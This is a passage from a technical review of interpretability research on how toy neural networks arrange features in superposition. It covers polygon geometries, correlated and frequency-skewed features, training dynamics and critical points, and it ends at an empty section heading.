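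The pentagon collapses into two antipodal pairs where their loss curves cross. In units where dropping an ordinary feature adds 1 to the loss, the two pairs have a loss of ρ, because their only error is on the dropped feature. In a regular pentagon with the best common length and bias, each active feature causes a total error of about 0.048, so the loss is 0.048(4+ρ). At ρ = 1, the pentagon's loss is much lower, at 0.24 compared with 1. As the unusual feature gets rarer, the loss of the two pairs falls much faster than the pentagon's, and the curves cross at ρ ≈ 0.2, which here means a density of about 0.01.

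This estimate is rough. Letting the corners move would help the pentagon and lower the crossing point, while inputs with two active features favour the pairs and raise it. But the estimate still shows why the change is sudden. A quite different arrangement can reach a lower loss than the pentagon while the pentagon is still stable.

Elhage and colleagues could see this crossing directly because training often ended in the worse of the two figures. They fitted each model several times and kept the one with the lowest loss, but they also plotted the others, which showed both loss curves on either side of the crossing. This is good evidence for a first-order change in this model. It is weaker support for their broader suggestion that uneven superposition can be understood as regular figures that deform and abruptly change into one another, because the experiment varied only one feature out of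 five.

### Do unequal features still form tight frames?

In an appendix, Ivanov and colleagues tried a larger case with 1,024 features, 256 dimensions and sparsities from 0.1 to 0.9. They report that D_i is proportional to the squared length of the feature's vector within each eigenspace, as it is for equal features. If this holds, a frequent feature can take a larger share than others in its eigenspace only by having a longer vector.

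The evidence is limited, since the appendix consists of a single sentence and several figures with placeholder captions. The argument that tight frames are stable under training covers only features with equal sparsity.

The stretched pentagon shows why this relationship is a weak test. With unit vectors and one feature twice as frequent as the rest, the five dimensionalities range from 0.395 to 0.405. Since the lengths are equal, exact proportionality would make the dimensionalities equal too, but a plot would barely show the difference. The angles change by several degrees, but in D_i, stronger negative overlaps on one side of a feature almost cancel the effect of the extra room on the other.

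### A thousand features of falling frequency

In language, a few words are very common and most are rare. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) gives the toy model features with this kind of distribution. The main experiments use 1,000 features, where the frequency of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i^α and on average one feature is active per input. For α = 1, the most common feature is active in about 13% of inputs and the rarest in about 0.013%. The number of hidden dimensions m ranges from 10 to 100.

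One experiment varied weight decay to control the amount of superposition separately from the data. With enough weight decay, the model kept roughly m features, where m is its number of dimensions. It kept mostly the frequent ones and shrank the vectors for the rest to nearly zero. With negative weight decay, which pulled every feature vector towards length 1, the model represented all 1,000 features. The number of features a network stores therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on the data.

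With the negative setting, the vectors split into two groups, one slightly longer than 1 and one slightly shorter. The longer vectors belong to the more frequent features and number about m²/2, or 450 when m = 30. This is close to m(m+1)/2, the largest possible size of a real equiangular tight frame (ETF). The shorter vectors, which belong to the rare features, overlap much more. In some runs their mean squared overlap is near 1 and hardly falls as m grows, which suggests that they occupy a small part of the space. In the perturbed pentagon, the rare feature's vector could shrink to zero, but here the training rule prevents that, so the rare features share directions, much as minority classes do in a classifier trained on classes of unequal size.

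Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the vectors of the more frequent features are ETF-like. One of Liu and colleagues' two pieces of evidence for this is that the mean squared overlap among the longer vectors matches the square of the Welch bound. This match is weaker evidence than it seems, because m²/2 random vectors in m dimensions also come very close. For 5,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the squared bound is 0.0098 and the expected value for random vectors is 0.0100.

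The variance of the absolute overlaps is more informative. It is zero in an exact ETF, and in most of the trained models it is well below that of random vectors, especially when the features have similar frequencies. So the frequent features are spread more evenly than random vectors, but they don't form an exact ETF. When frequencies fall steeply, the variance can exceed the random value because, according to Liu and colleagues, the most frequent features then take up more room than the others.

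### What uneven frequencies do to the loss

Liu and colleagues mainly studied how the loss falls as a model gets wider. If the model keeps only the m most frequent features, the loss is the total contribution of the dropped ones, so it depends on how quickly frequencies fall. If the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1).

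If the model stores every feature, most of the loss comes from interference. The squared overlaps among the frequent features are about 1/m, so the loss should fall as 1/m too. They found this for a wide range of distributions, including an exponential and a straight line. For steep distributions the loss falls faster, and over the whole range its exponent is close to

max(1, 2(α−1))

The proposed explanation for the second term is the crowded group. If only m²/2 features have small overlaps, the features beyond that point account for a share of all activity proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)). The loss falls at the same rate when these features dominate it.

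A further experiment casts some doubt on the division into two groups. Liu and colleagues repeated the runs with 50 to 150 dimensions, where m²/2 is more than 1,000 and every feature should fit in the uncrowded group. The exponent should have stayed at 1, but it still rose somewhat when α was above 1.5. They call their picture oversimplified and suggest that the room for a feature may shrink continuously as the feature becomes rarer. This would resemble the gradual bending of the pentagon more than its collapse. Liu and colleagues present the formula for the exponent as an observation and have not solved the model.

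### Overlaps in the output layers of language models

Liu and colleagues then compared the toy model with four families of language models: OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in a model's vocabulary as a feature, represented by its weight vector in the last layer. Token frequencies in four text collections followed a power law with α close to 1. Although the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions, no token's vector had zero length, so by their definition all of these models are in strong superposition.

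When the vectors are rescaled to length 1, their mean squared overlap falls roughly as 1/m across models, with considerable noise. The language models' loss also fits a power law in m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the toy model's exponent of 1.

The overlaps fit the toy model but reveal little about how the vectors are arranged. For 50,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap can't be lower than about 0.00098, and random vectors give about 0.001. Any tight frame reaches the minimum, including a degenerate one with 50 identical copies of each of 1,000 perpendicular vectors. A value near 1/m therefore shows that the token vectors fill the space fairly evenly, but it can't distinguish an ETF from antipodal pairs, random directions or duplicated vectors. Tokens are also only the most visible candidates for features, and these measurements don't cover whatever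 features the earlier layers use. Unlike the features in these toy models, tokens aren't independent. "Cats" and "dogs" can both follow "I like", and Liu and colleagues expect such shared contexts to pull the vectors of related tokens together.

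## What happens when features occur together or exclude one another?

If two features are independent and each has a density of 0.05, both are active in only 0.25% of inputs. If they always activate together, both are active in 5% of inputs, and neither is ever active alone. Inputs with only one active feature push independent features apart, so this repulsion doesn't apply between two features that always activate together.

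Elhage and colleagues built two kinds of dependent features. In a correlated set, a single random draw determines whether the features are all zero or all active, and each active feature takes its own random value between 0 and 1. The idealised example is an image classifier with one set of features for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors). In an anticorrelated set, all the features are zero with probability S, and otherwise exactly one, chosen at random, is active.

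Elhage and colleagues trained small models with two hidden dimensions on sets of correlated or anticorrelated features. The models place correlated features at right angles if there is room. If there isn't, they put them as close together as possible, and with even less room, they merge them into one direction. Anticorrelated features tend to overlap, with negative interference where possible. Elhage and colleagues inferred this from the solutions of a few small models, so it is a rough guide.

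### What it costs to share one dimension

Suppose that two equally important features a and b have density p, and that b is active in a fraction r of the inputs where a is active. With one dimension for both, the model can make them opposites (W = [1, −1]), merge them (W = [1/√2, 1/√2]) or keep only one. The expected squared errors, calculated from the model's definition, are:

| Strategy | Never together (r = 0) | Independent (r = p) | Always together (r = 1) | Any r |
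|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 0 | p²/3 | p/3 | pr/3 |
| Merged | p/3 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/12 | p(1/3 − r/4) |
| Keep one | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |

The first row shows why anticorrelated features are placed opposite each other. The loss from an antipodal pair is proportional to the probability that both features are active, as Guo and colleagues also find, so features that are never active together can share a line without adding loss. If two features are always active together, making them opposites gives a higher loss than dropping one of them. The best choice changes from opposites to merging at r = 4/7, or at about 0.58 if the model can adjust the length of the opposite vectors.

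The merged direction is (a+b)/√2, the first principal component of the pair. The network outputs the average of a and b for both features, so values of 0.8 and 0.6 both become 0.7. At a density of p = 0.1, merging has an expected error of 0.008, compared with 0.031 for keeping one feature. The advantage of merging shrinks as p increases and vanishes at p = 1, because both features are then always active and knowing that one is active gives no information about the other.

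Whether merging a and b beats keeping a alone also depends on their importance. If a has importance 1 and b has importance I, merging them equally is better when I is above 1/(7−6p), which is about one seventh for rare features. A direction tilted towards the more important feature does better than either option.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes the same trade-off in sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to look for feature directions in trained networks. It considers an autoencoder with a single direction for two features, one of which occurs only when the other, the base feature, does. The error is lowest when that direction is a blend of the base feature and the sum of the two features.

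### Why side by side is better than opposite

The middle preference is less obvious. Suppose that two features always activate together and the angle between them can't be 90°. With unit lengths and zero biases, a cosine of −0.5 actually causes less error than a cosine of +0.5, at 0.125 against 0.167 for each input where they are active. The order reverses once the model can adjust the lengths:

| Size of the cosine | Error if positive | Error if negative |
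|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.036 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.292 |

When two features are active together and their vectors have a positive cosine, each raises the other's reading, and shortening the vectors largely corrects the excess. If the cosine is negative, each lowers the other's reading. Lengthening the vectors can make up for some of the loss, but when a reading falls below zero, the ReLU sets it to zero and no change of length restores the value.

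### From a hexagon to principal components

In another experiment, Elhage and colleagues had a model store six features in two dimensions. The features formed three pairs, and the two features in each pair always activated together, but with independent values. When the pairs activated rarely, the model arranged the features as a hexagon with paired features side by side. As the pairs activated more often, the two features in each pair moved towards each other and merged. When the pairs activated very often, the solution was the same as principal component analysis (PCA).

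In a hexagon of independent features, an absent feature gets a strong false reading when both its neighbours are active. That can't happen here, because one of those neighbours is the feature's own partner, which is absent whenever the feature is. When only one pair is active, with values a and b, the nearest absent features receive (a−b)/2 and (b−a)/2 before the bias and the ReLU. The contributions from a and b partly cancel, and cancel completely if a = b.

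The sum direction of each pair has variance 7p/12 − p²/2, while the difference direction has variance p/12. At p = 0.5, these are 0.167 and 0.042. PCA therefore loses little variance by dropping the differences, but this removes the information that distinguishes the two features in a pair. Two dimensions can't hold all three sums, and because the sums have equal variance, PCA alone doesn't determine which plane to keep.

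Elhage and colleagues describe PCA and superposition as complementary strategies. A model tends toward PCA as features become more correlated and toward superposition as they become sparser, and it can mix the two when features are both sparse and correlated.

### Nearly perpendicular sets in a crowded space

Elhage and colleagues also trained a larger model on two sets of correlated features. The model as a whole was in superposition, but the feature directions within each set were nearly perpendicular. They call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If real networks have the same structure, the active features would hardly interfere on inputs that activate only one set, and researchers could safely analyse those inputs with PCA.

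How often features are active together explains the pattern. An overlap between two features in the same set causes an error whenever that set is active, which happens with probability p. An overlap between features in different sets affects both at once only when both sets are active, which happens with probability p² if the sets are independent.

Two sets of m features fit especially well in m dimensions when the first set takes m perpendicular directions and the second takes their exact opposites. If only one set is active, the model reproduces every feature without error. For two sets of three features in three dimensions, this arrangement is an octahedron, and training often produces it. If each antipodal pair came from a single set instead, its two features would interfere every time they were active. Both arrangements have the same Gram matrix up to the order of the features, and every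 D_i is 1/2, so neither the geometric shape nor the feature dimensionality shows whether opposite features come from different sets.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested how much correlations determine the arrangement. Their small network passes its input through a narrow layer and outputs the class with the most evidence. When the inputs were independent, the arrangement of the class directions varied with the random seed. When inputs were correlated in pairs, the directions within each pair became perpendicular, but the rest of the arrangement was not constrained. When neighbouring classes in a cycle tended to be active together, the order of the directions around the circle was nearly always the same. The result for pairs is evidence that the preference for right angles also holds in a model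 with a different loss. Together, the results imply that correlations make separately trained networks more alike.

### Features that exclude one another

At most one feature in an anticorrelated set is active at a time, so the set's features can interfere with one another only in the one-active part of the loss. A model can store up to 2m such features in m dimensions with no error at any density, as long as none of their inner products is positive. For example, a triangle of three features fails when all three are active, but that input never occurs if the features are mutually exclusive.

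An exclusive antipodal pair is hard to distinguish from a single feature that can be positive or negative, so whether to count it as one feature or two is partly a matter of definition. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) constructed such pairs and tested two kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. A standard one, whose activations can't be negative, learned two opposite directions for each pair. A version with signed activations needed only one direction and used the activation's sign to tell the features apart.

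Ivanov and colleagues add that features may also share dimensions because the network's computation depends on the relationship between them, such as the order of the days of the week. Such relationships don't help the toy model, which only has to reproduce each feature.

### Prieto and colleagues: words in superposition

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argue that correlated features can make interference useful. They kept the ReLU output model but replaced its artificial features with the 10,000 most frequent words left in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text, after removing common function words such as prepositions. Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears there and 0 otherwise. This gives about 1.6 million training inputs with realistic correlations and known features.

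The argument starts from the linear model. If the inputs vary along only m directions, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct them perfectly. For centred data, the interference on feature i is then

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

A feature with squared length 0.3 supplies 30% of its own reading, and the other active features supply the remaining 70%. The smallest example has two on/off features that always have the same value. With W = [1/√2, 1/√2], each feature contributes half of its own reading and half of its partner's, and both outputs are exact.

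This solution also needs smaller weights. If a model stores n features at length 1 and filters the interference with a ReLU, its squared weights must add up to about n. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to only m. Weight decay therefore favours the projection, especially when m is much smaller than n.

In a smaller experiment, the model switched between the two strategies as the number of dimensions changed. Prieto and colleagues generated 12 on/off features from a hidden position on a circle, so that features close together on the circle tend to be active together. A linear model always learned the principal components. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU model also learned this circular structure, but with six to ten it formed antipodal pairs. Six dimensions are exactly enough for 12 features in pairs, and pairing each feature with the one on the far side of the circle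 causes the least interference because those two are the least likely to be active at the same time. With 12 dimensions, all the features were perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

### When interference helps

On the Wikipedia text, words with related meanings formed clusters in a model with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions unless Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. The 12 months formed a circle in calendar order, with words such as "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. The pictures of clusters come from UMAP, which flattens many dimensions into two and can distort distances, but two other methods also showed the clusters. Clusters and circles also appeared with a second text collection and in a two-layer transformer trained to list the words it had seen so far.

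A purely linear readout, trained to check whether the ReLU was needed, recovered 98% of the months' variance even though no two months were perpendicular. For an independent antipodal pair, a linear readout can recover at most half of the variance. In the model with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered at least that much for the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach the same threshold. Most of the words that the model recovers this well therefore still rely on the ReLU.

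The word "Beatles" is an example of the two mechanisms working together. When it is the only active word, the model barely reconstructs it. In real passages, the model recovers more than half of the word's variance, and in 81% of passages containing it, the other words improve the reconstruction. When related words appear without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false signal for it. But the model reconstructs words poorly in unusual contexts. When "Christmas" is the only active word, for example, the model outputs about 0.2 for it instead of 1.

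Someone who tested this model by activating one feature at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that it hardly represents "Beatles". In Shi and colleagues' formula, the expected error of a linear readout depends on the covariance of the features as well as their overlaps. A Gram matrix that causes large errors on independent features can cause none on correlated ones.

Words formed clusters by meaning even when the model reconstructed them poorly, recovering less than 30% of their variance. Prieto and colleagues suggest that the model projects these words onto directions shared by related words but lacks the capacity to reconstruct each one separately.

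### Where the circles come from

Twelve months equally spaced around a circle form a regular polygon, but for a different reason than the pentagon of independent features. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal components are sine and cosine waves, and the two slowest waves place the months at equal angles. Months that often occur together are neighbours. In the pentagon, the features are interchangeable, so their order is arbitrary. Comparing the order of the features with how often they occur together can therefore help distinguish the two arrangements.

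Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived such circles mathematically for word-embedding models, which represent words by their co-occurrence statistics. They also found that the geometry persists when they remove every sentence that mentions two months. They explain this by a hidden variable that controls the statistics. The time of year could be this variable, since it also affects which other words appear near each month. So the months need not occur together directly, which qualifies the simplest reading of Prieto and colleagues' account. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to derive the circle of fifths for musical chords.

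Some circles form without correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained one network to add numbers modulo 113 and another to give the compass direction from one US city to another, both on uncorrelated inputs. The first network arranged numbers in circles, and the second arranged cities as a map. Each network stores a quantity, such as a sine or a longitude, because the calculation requires it. Keeping only the directions for the map coordinates left the second network with 93% accuracy, while removing them reduced its accuracy to 22%.

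### What survives of the polytopes

Antipodal pairs hold up better under correlation than other arrangements. In the 12-feature experiment, they reappeared as soon as there was room for them, and they work even better for mutually exclusive features than for independent ones. Regular figures with more features, such as triangles and pentagons, are more easily disrupted because their symmetry depends on the features being interchangeable. They can still form when every pair of features is equally correlated, but a triangle works poorly for three features that always activate together, because their vectors cancel when their values are equal.

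Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove two limits on how many active features can be recovered. The higher limit assumes that features activate independently, so only the lower, worst-case limit holds for any pattern of co-activation.

Correlations also make the geometric figures harder to find, because sparse autoencoders can blend correlated features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports a toy model with five features in which a sparse autoencoder was limited to slightly too few active directions per input. Its directions included positive amounts of positively correlated features and negative amounts of anticorrelated ones, but did not mix features when the correlation was zero. The angles between such mixed directions can therefore differ from the angles between the network's own features.

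## Does training reach these shapes, and by what path?

We can find the best arrangement of features by comparing losses. Training instead uses gradient descent, which starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss. It can therefore stop at an arrangement that no small change improves, even if a better one exists.

### Jumps in dimensionality

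Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature throughout the training of one model, whose many interchangeable features ended up in antipodal pairs. Some features jumped from one value to another rather than drifting smoothly towards 1/2, and some swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second.

Swapping two interchangeable features can't lower the loss by itself, because relabelling features leaves the loss unchanged. The drops in loss must come from something else that happens at the same time, such as the model starting to represent another feature. Dimensionality can also exaggerate a change, because when a feature's vector is tiny, its dimensionality can jump with almost no effect on the loss.

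Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models are made up of many small jumps like these. This is plausible because a single jump would be hard to see on a plot. If a model stores 60 of 400 equal features, the 340 it drops account for most of its loss, so storing one more lowers the loss by only about 0.3%. But they show the jumps in only one model and describe this part of their work as a brief detour.

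### From a linear start to an octahedron

When a model has three hidden dimensions, we can watch the geometric arrangement of its features change during training. Elhage and colleagues trained such a model on six features in two correlated sets of three, where each set is active or absent as a whole. Training went through distinct stages, each visible in the loss curve and corresponding to a simple geometric change.

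The model first learned a solution like principal component analysis. A short calculation shows that if each set has density p, the direction in which its three features rise and fall together has 10 − 9p times the variance of any direction that distinguishes them. Chen and colleagues note that linear networks learn their strongest components first, so the three features of a set should start out bunched around one direction and separate later.

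The next stage varied from run to run. Sometimes the model went straight to an antiprism, with one triangle turned 60° from the other, and sometimes it sorted the features into antipodal pairs. Elhage and colleagues presume that the path depends on which figure the model is closest to when the previous stage ends. The final figure, an octahedron in which opposite features come from different sets, seemed to be "a strong attractor".

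An antiprism needs only one more adjustment to become an octahedron. Suppose that all six vectors have length 1, with one set at height t above the middle plane and the other at height t below it. Each feature then has an exact opposite in the other set, whatever the height. The inner product between two features in the same set is

(3t² − 1)/2

When t is close to 1, each set is tightly bunched and the inner product between two features in the same set is close to 1. As t² falls to 1/3, this inner product falls to zero and the figure becomes a regular octahedron. The features in a set then no longer interfere, although they are always active together.

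Elhage and colleagues connect the early stage to a theorem that two-layer networks tend to learn a linear approximation first, but note that their data don't quite meet its conditions. They also cite earlier work in which networks trained on hierarchical features split their vectors in much the same way.

### Runs that stop at a worse figure

Training can end at a figure that isn't the best, as in the experiment with one unusual feature in a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues found gradient descent much harder with two hidden dimensions than with three. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) had the same difficulty in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*. They used 50,000 updates, computed each one from the whole training set, and gradually reduced the step size. All three choices seemed to matter. In some experiments they also trained from several random starts and kept the best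 result. With more than three dimensions, the outcome depended much less on these choices.

A likely reason is that neighbouring features in a plane can't change places without one turning through the other's direction, where the interference between them is greatest, whereas in three dimensions one can go around the other.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Tom Henighan and Chris Olah describe another oddity of two-dimensional models. When a model trains on a limited number of examples, the examples' hidden vectors occasionally lie on two circles of different sizes. Henighan and Olah believe this is a quirk of optimisation in two dimensions.

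The blog post *Feature Geometry in Toy Models* examines two possible reasons why some runs end in a hexagon instead of a pentagon: the starting weights and the optimiser (the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change of weights). An experiment that swapped one feature's starting weights suggests that the starting weights are the reason. These are one person's informal experiments, so the findings are tentative until someone repeats them over many runs.

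A pentagon, a hexagon and a set of two antipodal pairs all use the whole plane, since the feature dimensionalities in each add up to 2. Training can therefore satisfy the condition in Ivanov and colleagues' theorem, that the total equals the number of dimensions, without finding the arrangement with the lowest loss.

### Polygons where training slows down

Chen and colleagues worked out which shapes can slow training. They studied models with two hidden dimensions in the limit of very sparse data, where exactly one feature is active in each input. They looked for critical points, which are settings of the weights and biases where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Gradient descent slows down near a critical point, whether it is a minimum or a saddle, where the loss can still decrease in some direction.

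Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if their vectors have the right length and bias. When the model has more features than the polygon has corners, each leftover feature can have either a negative bias, which keeps its output at 0, or a bias equal to its average value. The square, which is two antipodal pairs, also has variants in which large negative biases keep the outputs of some of its own features at 0. For six features, this gives 18 families of critical points, and Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found them all.

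The table lists five of these families for six features. The loss is the average squared error per input, and the last column measures complexity.

| Figure | Features recovered | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one silenced corner, both leftover features guessed at their average | 3 | 0.153 | Lower than in the next row (estimate) |
| Square, one leftover feature guessed at its average | 4 | 0.104 | About 5 (estimate) |
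| Pentagon, leftover feature always read as 0 | 5 | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, leftover feature guessed at its average | 5 | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The local learning coefficient λ measures how precisely the weights have to be set. The volume of nearby settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of a minimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ. A figure with a low λ has many nearby settings with almost the same loss, so it takes less information to specify. Halving ε shrinks the volume by a factor of about 360 for the hexagon but only 128 for the first pentagon.

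In simple cases, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small move changes the loss. Six features in two dimensions have 18 parameters: 12 weights and six biases. Rotating the whole figure doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions, so the hexagon has λ = 8.5. In the first pentagon, the leftover feature's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss. That leaves 14 directions, so λ = 7.

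This freedom helps explain why training can get stuck at a pentagon. As long as the leftover feature has a short enough vector and a negative enough bias, its output is 0 on every input and its vector doesn't affect the other outputs. Small changes to its weights then don't change the loss, so gradient descent doesn't move them. If its bias instead equals the feature's average value, a calculation from the model's loss shows that giving the feature a small vector raises the loss while the pentagon stays fixed. In both cases, the model would have to change a lot to reach the hexagon.

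Chen and colleagues tested whether training stops at these figures by starting 30 runs from slightly disturbed squares and training them on 1,000 examples. About a quarter of the runs jumped from one figure to another. One run passed through the first three rows of the table, and its loss stayed level for a while at each before dropping to the next. The estimated λ rose with every drop. In a second experiment, 400 runs from more varied starting points also spent much of their time at losses that match known critical points.

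The agreement between the predicted and observed losses is good evidence that these figures shape training in this small model. It doesn't show how often an ordinary run would reach them, because Chen and colleagues chose the disturbed squares to make jumps easier to observe. Their estimates of λ are also rough. Some are negative, which is impossible for λ, so only the order of the estimates is informative.

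### More training and more data

Chen and colleagues then compared the path of training with the effect of having more data. For this they used Bayesian statistics, which doesn't follow a path at all. It gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, based on how well it fits T training examples and how plausible it was beforehand. The most probable figure is roughly the one that minimises

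T × L + λ log T + c

where L is the loss and c is a constant that is larger for figures with larger weights. When there are few examples, λ and c can outweigh the loss, which favours simpler figures. As T grows, the loss becomes decisive.

The totals for the first pentagon and the hexagon in the table are equal at about 601 examples. Chen and colleagues sampled weight settings according to their probability and found that the hexagon did take over between 600 and 700 examples. They advise against reading much into the results below 400 examples, where the samples are harder to sort into figures. With five features in total, the same method showed two antipodal pairs giving way to a pentagon.

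More data and more training both favour figures with lower loss and higher complexity, but the sequences don't fully match. As data grows, the theory predicts a square, then a pentagon, then a hexagon. During training, the square can become a pentagon, and the model can then start to output the leftover feature's average, but Chen and colleagues never saw the final change to a hexagon. They suggest the pentagon and hexagon may be too far apart or separated by a high barrier, or the jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given training step.

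They therefore propose only a one-way link: when training jumps from one figure to another, the same switch also occurs as the amount of data grows. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their analysis supports it for most of the jumps they observed and is inconclusive for two.

The test is less demanding than it sounds because, if we ignore the constant c, any jump that lowers the loss has a matching switch exactly when it also raises λ. The results are therefore evidence that training moves towards more complex figures, but not that the Bayesian switches cause the jumps. They also come from data in which features are never active together. The hexagon works poorly when two features are active, so the pentagon may be the better figure in denser data, and a run that stops at the pentagon may not be stuck.

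### When training examples form the polygons

With very little data, the polygons consist of training examples instead of features. Henighan and colleagues gave the toy model 10,000 features, each active in 0.1% of inputs, and rescaled every input to length 1. When they trained two-dimensional models on a small number of examples, T, the feature vectors looked disordered, but the hidden vectors of the examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The examples never occur together and all have the same length, so the model can use its biases to remove the interference between them exactly. From about 5,000 examples, five of the features formed a pentagon. At intermediate values of T, neither the features nor the examples formed a clean figure, and the error on new inputs rose before it fell. In a replication published with the paper, Adam Jermyn found the same three regimes, but the pentagon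 appeared only at 20,000 examples, and neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the difference. Jermyn also varied the sparsity and found that the model switched from representing examples to representing features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the data. A single example repeated five times among 30,000 could replace one of the pentagon's five features.

### More competition and longer training

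In the May 2023 notes, Henighan and Olah return to their finding that figures can become cleaner when more features compete for space and when training lasts longer. They call this competition feature pressure and define it as the number of features the model would ideally represent divided by the number of dimensions it has for them.

The effect of longer training fits the pattern of plateaus and sudden drops, since a short run may end before the last drop. The effect of competition is stranger, because the model ends up ignoring the extra features. Henighan and Olah wrote that they were confused by it. They guessed that either the ignored features still have tiny vectors that add noise, or the model is making real use of many tiny features in superposition.

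Both guesses require the ignored features to keep some length, and Henighan and colleagues' pentagon suggests that they do. Its features had dimensionalities noticeably below 2/5, which the researchers attribute to small contributions from the other 9,995 features. If those features' vectors point evenly in all directions, lengths less than 1% of the pentagon vectors' length are enough to lower the pentagon's dimensionalities from 0.40 to 0.35. This doesn't explain why such small vectors would make a figure cleaner, though.

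Anthropic asks readers to treat these notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares briefly at a lab meeting. The observation also qualifies Elhage and colleagues' statement that the number of features doesn't matter once it is much larger than the number of dimensions. That may be true of how many features a model stores, but how regular their arrangement is still depends on the competition.

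## Do other losses, activation functions and architectures give the same shapes?

The pentagons and antiprisms come from one network design. Its inputs are never negative, the same weights store and read each feature, a ReLU acts on every output, and training minimises the squared error on each feature. Changing any of these can change the arrangement of features.

### A network that adds up its features

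Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model computes a function of its features instead of storing them. Its output, ‖Wx‖² + b, should match the importance-weighted sum Σ v_i x_i². Its inputs can be positive or negative, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose two equally important features share one dimension. With W = [1, −1], the output is (x₁ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂. With W = [1, 1], the last term is +2x₁x₂. Both outputs are exact when only one feature is active and have the same squared error when both are active, so opposite directions have no advantage over identical ones.

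Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity (D_i) as a budget of m dimensions that the network divides among its features. For uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, D_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and its linear readout, the i-th entry of WᵀWx. If the lengths stay fixed, raising D_i lowers the loss at the rate

2(‖W_i‖² / D_i)²

At the optimum, this rate is the same for all features that share dimensions, because otherwise the network could lower its loss by shifting capacity from one feature to another. The ratio ‖W_i‖²/D_i is then the same for all of them. This ratio is always constant within a single tight frame, so one large block meets the condition automatically.

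When features differ in importance, small perpendicular groups usually can't give each feature its best dimensionality, because the dimensionalities in each group must add up to a whole number. Take four features in two dimensions with importances 1.5, 1.2, 1 and 0.5, each active 10% of the time with uniformly distributed values. The best dimensionalities are 0.77, 0.59, 0.47 and 0.17. No smaller set of these adds up to a whole number, so the four features have to form a single group. When all features are equally important, small groups can do as well as a large one but no better. For example, with six features in three dimensions, three antipodal pairs have the same loss as the six diagonals of the icosahedron.

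### Heavy tails

Whether features share dimensions at all depends on the kurtosis K, the average of x_i⁴, which is large when a variable is usually near zero but occasionally extreme. With the best length for each D_i, the rate becomes

2[(K−1)v_i / ((K−3)D_i + 2)]²

If K is above 3, the rate falls as D_i grows, so it pays to spread capacity over many features. If K is below 3, the rate rises, so each feature gets a whole dimension or nothing. Making a feature sparser divides its kurtosis by its density p, which gives these thresholds:

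| Values when active | K | Features can share dimensions if |
|---|---|---|
| Two values, ±a | 1/p | p < 1/3 |
| Uniform between −a and a | 9/(5p) | p < 0.6 |
| Normal | 3/p | p < 1 |
| Laplace (two-sided exponential) | 6/p | Always |

Features with a Laplace distribution can share dimensions in this model even if they are always active, so sparsity is only one way to get superposition. Normally distributed features that are always active are exactly on the boundary between sharing dimensions and not sharing them. The joint distribution of independent normal variables with equal variance is the same in every direction, so nothing in the inputs distinguishes the feature directions from others.

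Above K = 3, the arrangement changes smoothly with importance. With six features in three dimensions and K = 18, a feature shares dimensions if it is between 0.18 and 2.1 times as important as each of the others. Over that range, its dimensionality rises steadily from 0 to 1. At K = 3, the range shrinks to a point, and the feature jumps from being unrepresented to having its own dimension.

### Changing the activation function

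Scherlis and colleagues also trained their model with ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), replacing the square in both the target and the network. All three versions had a sharp jump for mild sparsity and a smooth transition for high sparsity. They compared these results with Elhage and colleagues' model, using the same three functions, and found that dimensionality in that model stayed close to 1/2 over a large region, which they interpret as antipodal pairs.

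Feature dimensionality here stays close to 1/2 when importance changes, which suggests pairs more strongly than a value of 1/2 alone would. In Elhage and colleagues' model with six features in three dimensions, a feature stayed in superposition even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with five dimensions it did not.

The losses of the ReLU model explain this. To give one feature its own dimension out of three, the model has to fit the other five into a plane, and the best pentagon adds about 0.08p to the loss, where p is the feature density. Leaving a feature of importance I in an antipodal pair adds about Ip²/6. The pair is therefore better until I reaches roughly 0.5/p, which is 50 at a density of 0.01. With five dimensions, the model can free a dimension by pairing two of the other features, so a feature gets its own dimension as soon as it is the most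 important.

### Changing the loss

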